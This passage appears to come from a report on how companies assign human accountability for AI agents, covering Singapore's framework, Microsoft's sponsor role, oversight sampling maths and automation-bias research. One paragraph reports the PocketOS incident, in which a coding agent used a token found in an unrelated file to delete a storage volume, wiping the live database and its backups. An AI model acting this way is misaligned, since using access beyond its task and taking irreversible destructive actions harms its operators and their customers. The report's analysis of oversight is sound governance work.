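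Strict liability may still encourage a company to put someone in charge of preventing failures, because the company has to pay for every one. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the failures cost. If the refund agent makes 20 mistakes a month and each costs the retailer $50 to correct, the total is $1,000, which may be far less than the agent saves on clerks. The retailer could pay this every month without investigating why the mistakes happen. Customers who did not notice a mistake, or did not think it was worth complaining about, would get nothing. Someone at the retailer would have to look for these customers, and she would need the authority to change the agent once she knew how many there were.

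## Employers that name a human owner for each AI agent

Some employers already put a named person in charge of each AI agent before it starts work. In *Who's in control of your business?*, the compliance expert L. Stephan Vincze (2026) argues that any company should be able to show where it uses AI, who owns each application, and that someone checks the outputs. Many companies don't do this. Stuff (2026) describes organisations where people get involved only after an agent has acted, when a price looks wrong or a customer complains. They may correct the price, but nobody has decided who should explain what happened.

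Naming someone in advance settles that, but it is less clear what the named person can do in the role, or whether having it makes her more careful.

### Singapore's guidance for companies

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's (MDDI) announcement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework applies to companies that buy agents as well as those that build their own. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide, so it has less force than the rules under which British regulators fined Abarca.

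The framework has four steps, which Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists:

1. Assess the risks and limit the agent's powers.
2. Make humans accountable at critical points.
3. Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life.
4. Train the people who use the agent and tell them what they need to know.

The phrase "critical points" implies that people will not approve everything. The retailer might treat any refund above $200 as a critical point and send it to a clerk for approval. The head of refunds would then be accountable for setting the $200 threshold, and the clerk for the refunds she approved.

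Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* reports that the framework's general principle is to hold humans ultimately accountable for what agents decide. Like the UN's declaration on autonomous weapons, this rules out blaming the machine but doesn't identify which human is accountable. A company could accept the principle and still have several managers who each believe another is responsible for the agent.

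Khatri, Seetoh and Huang (2026), in *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, advised companies to start immediately by defining what each agent may do and arranging meaningful human oversight. When the framework launched, the government agency that wrote it was still asking for comments and for case studies from companies that had managed agents.

### The sponsor in Microsoft's directory

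Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a service that gives each AI agent an identity in a company's directory, so that the company can control which systems the agent may use. Microsoft recommends that every agent have a designated party who is accountable for its actions, its access and its security. The company can record three roles for an agent:

| Role | Who can hold it | What it involves | Required |
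|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A person or a group | Answering for the agent's purpose, reviewing its access, disabling or deleting it | Yes, at least one |
| Owner | A person or a software account | Running the agent technically, including how it proves its identity | No |
| Manager | A person | Having the agent as a subordinate in the company hierarchy and requesting access for it | No |

Microsoft's "owner" is a technical administrator. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* describes the sponsor as the business owner, so the sponsor is the closest match to an accountable person. Requiring a sponsor and leaving the technical owner optional is sensible, because someone has to decide what the agent is for even if software handles its daily administration.

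The sponsor can disable or delete the agent without first persuading an engineer that something is wrong, and she can control what it has access to. In a demonstration, Microsoft set up a bundle of permissions for agents that do personnel work. An agent could request the bundle, but the request needed a business justification and the sponsor's approval. If the head of refunds were a sponsor, she could turn down her agent's request for the whole customer database and ask why it needed more than one customer's record at a time.

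But approving an agent's access to a system does not restrict how the agent uses it, such as whom it emails, so the retailer still needs separate limits in its email and payment systems.

A sponsor's power to refuse deployment depends on how the company fills the role. Because each agent needs at least one sponsor, a company that appoints only willing sponsors cannot register an agent that nobody will answer for. But an administrator or the agent's technical owner can add a sponsor, so an employer that wants people to accept the role freely has to ask them before entering their names.

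In this service, "one named human" is less definite than it sounds, partly because a group can be a sponsor. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it planned to allow more types of group later in the year. Group sponsorship is useful because an agent may need to be shut down while its only sponsor is on holiday. But if twelve people jointly sponsor an agent and none of them reviewed its access last month, each can say they thought a colleague had done it. British bankers escaped blame after 2008 with much the same excuse. A company could use a group to ensure that someone is always available and still record which member has to explain the agent's behaviour.

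The other concerns what happens when a sponsor leaves. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says the service automatically makes the departing sponsor's manager the new sponsor. This prevents the forgotten agents that Weinstock calls strays, but the manager may inherit an agent she did not approve and does not understand. If three members of her team leave in a year and each sponsored 20 agents, she inherits 60.

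It would be unfair to hold an agent's new owner accountable immediately for every limit her predecessor set. She can fairly answer for what she does next, such as reading the records, testing the agent's limits and suspending it if she is not satisfied. A company could give her two weeks to accept each agent and switch off any she hasn't accepted by then. The company also needs to keep her predecessor's reasons for the limits on file, because someone who has left is hard to question.

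### Naming a person and governing the system

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed. The percentages work out to 16 who agreed, five who strongly agreed, three who were neutral and five who disagreed or strongly disagreed.

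Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, one of the panellists, distinguished engineering autonomy from moral or legal autonomy. An agent may choose its own steps and still be unable to bear responsibility for them. He feared that the more people say agents "decide", the more easily firms and governments can avoid blame, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the phrase "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction".

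Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents this way. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management took a position in between. She would not treat agents as autonomous decision makers when the stakes are high, but thought doing so might be fine in other cases.

This dispute is partly about words, since the retailer can accurately say that its agent decides refunds and still require the head of refunds to answer for those decisions. Governance fails if the inquiry stops at the agent, but Marwala is right that it need not stop there. Walsh's distinction is more useful for deciding how much a person should check than for deciding whether anyone should answer, because refusing a thousand small refunds can do as much harm as refusing one large one. The poll measured opinions about an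 ambiguous sentence and is not evidence that any particular company's arrangements failed.

In the article that reported the poll, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron and two colleagues at BCG advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. They also advised companies to "govern the system, not the agent". They used "the system" to mean the developers who built the agent, the company that deploys it and the people who decided what it would be used for, and said that these parties should continue to share responsibility.

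SmarterArticles argues that these recommendations are in tension. A company can name an owner in a minute, but governing everyone who shaped an agent takes far more work, so the company may name an owner and neglect the governance. The named employee could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's choices.

The two recommendations are compatible if the named person has a right to answers from the others. The developer's contract must require it to tell the head of refunds when it changes the model, and the employer must require the IT department to give her the agent's logs. If a regulator questions her, she could then provide evidence that leads to the developer, instead of only reporting that nobody answered her.

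What the named person is responsible for also matters. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, reports that DBS, a Singaporean bank, uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and that people at the bank are responsible for the final analysis. If each agent had its own owner and nobody owned the memo, as many as 80 people could each be responsible for only a small part of a mistaken loan. Making someone responsible for the memo avoids this, and a person can read a memo. Lorica warns that most published accounts of such systems come from the companies involved.

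### One manager with 200 agents

"Every decision" is the harder part of the panel article's advice. Suppose the retailer adds agents for stock, deliveries and supplier orders until one manager sponsors 200. Each agent takes 500 actions a day, such as sending an email or changing an order.

Together they take 200 × 500 = 100,000 actions a day. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so the manager has 0.288 seconds for each action if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking one day's actions would take about 833 hours, which is a day's work for about 104 people.

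So she cannot review each action, and it would be unfair to punish her for missing one. Vincze calls it "accountability theater" when a company relies on a reviewer who lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI's answer. This manager may have the training and authority, but more of either would not give her time to review every action.

A person who is the named owner of 200 AI agents can still decide what they are able to do. If she caps each agent's payments at $1,000 a day, together they can pay out at most $200,000 a day. If that is too much to risk, she can lower the cap to $100, which reduces the maximum to $20,000. She can work this out without predicting any individual payment, and her board can reasonably ask her why she chose the figure.

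Such limits must also cover any workarounds an agent finds. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a car rental platform. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, had given a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of a system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token (a digital key) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service to his customers.

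Crane was clearly in charge of that agent, because he ran the company and had deployed it himself, but this did not protect the database. Owners need to check what an agent can reach as well as what they have allowed it to use, and keep live keys and backups where the agent cannot reach them.

An owner can also monitor agents without reading everything. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its actions afterwards, watching for serious failures while it works, and steering it. A scientist with one agent may manage all three. Someone with 200 is unlikely to be able to steer each one, but she can audit a sample and have software alert her to unusual behaviour.

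Suppose she employs one full-time reviewer, who checks 960 randomly chosen actions a day at 30 seconds each. If the agents get 0.2% of their actions wrong, they make about 200 errors a day, and the reviewer will see about two. Such a check is much better for noticing that the error rate has changed than for catching individual errors, nearly all of which it misses. At the usual rate, the sample would contain six or more errors only about one day in 70. If the rate rose to 1%, the sample would contain that many on more than nine days in ten.

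The sample often misses one bad agent among 200 good ones. An agent that gets 10% of its actions wrong makes 50 errors a day, but the chance that none of them appears in that day's sample is about 62%. The manager therefore needs separate figures for each agent, such as complaints, reversed orders and total payments, and an alert when one agent's figures diverge from the rest.

Finally, she can answer for how quickly she can stop the agents. If they spread their work evenly over eight hours, together they take about 208 actions a minute. Suppose all 200 run on the same model and the developer introduces a fault in an update. If the manager needs ten minutes to shut them down, they will take about 2,000 more actions. If she has to disable them individually at a minute each, the last one will keep working for more than three hours. A switch that stops them all at once would avoid most of that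 delay, and she can test it before a fault occurs.

### Whether being accountable makes people more careful

The reviewer's sample is useful only if she pays attention to it, and two errors in 960 actions give her little to stay alert for. Psychologists have tested whether making people accountable helps them stay attentive when they use automated aids.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an aid's signals instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid despite better evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation,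 cites this experiment and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but remarks that there is surprisingly little research on how accountability works with modern technology.

The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make either kind of error. Holding some of the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

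The researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability at random, so the experiment doesn't show that the feeling makes pilots check their instruments more. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment also doesn't show that official duties are ineffective, because professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add nothing. Still, entering a manager's name in a directory is more like giving an instruction than creating the feeling, so an employer has little reason to expect the entry alone to improve anyone's attention.

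Better agents may make the problem worse. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them recommendations from an AI whose quality he randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent more time and effort and were less likely to accept the AI's preferred candidate automatically.

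If a retailer replaces its agent with a more accurate one, its reviewers may therefore catch a smaller proportion of the remaining errors. Overall results might still improve, because there are fewer errors to catch. If the manager tests her reviewers with planted mistakes, she should repeat the test after the change, because people who reviewed the old agent well may not do as well with the new one.

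What people call the agent may matter too. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report on a study of more than 1,200 managers. When researchers presented the AI as an employee, the managers found 18% fewer errors. The share of accountability for errors that they assigned to individuals fell by nine percentage points, and the share they assigned to the AI rose by eight.

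The two shifts were similar in size, which suggests that people may have moved some of the responsibility from a colleague to the software, much as they might from one colleague to another. This is a reason for caution about the manager role in Microsoft's directory, which shows managers the agents "reporting to them", the way a company describes staff. A directory listing may not have the same effect as the presentation in the study, but a company loses nothing by listing its agents as systems that a person runs.

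### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

A sponsor may never meet any of the people her agent affects. Someone at a counter or on the phone often has to explain the agent's actions instead. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who had used AI systems at work for at least three months (*From Tool to Agent*, 2026).

The six doctors among them made the final decisions themselves and used the AI for suggestions. Five people, in jobs ranging from restaurant crew to director of recruiting, were expected to follow the AI's output. The remaining five were bankers and loan officers who had to explain the results after software approved or rejected their customers' loans. Lee and colleagues call someone in this position an "explainer-of-record".

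One banker said of customers who had just been turned down, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two clients, one referred by the other, whose situations seemed very similar. The software approved one and rejected the other, and all he could do was apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought these circumstances should count in the customer's favour, but the software gave them little opportunity to add this information or change the result.

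These workers are held partly accountable without the authority that would make it fair, and that lack of authority is a bigger problem than the software's unpredictability. If the software followed one fixed rule, such as rejecting everyone who had ever been bankrupt, the branch managers could predict every rejection but would still be defending a rule they had not chosen and could not change. The person who chose the rule could fairly answer for it, even if she could not predict who would apply.

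The study is small. All the explainers worked in finance, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell how much of the problem comes from the role and how much from the industry. They did not interview customers or the people who chose or designed the systems. The systems were lending, scheduling and clinical tools rather than agents that carry out long tasks. The interviews are also older than the paper, since Lee and colleagues published another part of the same sessions in 2024. The interviews are good evidence that employers can separate the duty to explain from the power to decide, but they don't show how often this happens with AI agents.

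SmarterArticles describes a field study that offers some support. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and also found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. Once workers stopped learning anything from the people who heard their explanations, having to explain tended to push them towards agreeing with the AI.

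The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Choosing something else, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". Because people were accountable for disagreeing with the AI but not for agreeing with it, they had a reason to stop checking its recommendations.

The retailer could easily make this mistake by requiring a clerk to write a paragraph whenever she overturns one of the agent's refusals but nothing when she upholds one, which would make upholding refusals faster. The head of refunds could instead ask for a short reason in a random selection of cases, whichever way the clerk decided. That would make the clerk accountable for accuracy, which helped in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The clerk also needs to see the agent's evidence, be able to reverse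 a wrong refusal, and have a way to tell the head of refunds when a complaint keeps recurring.
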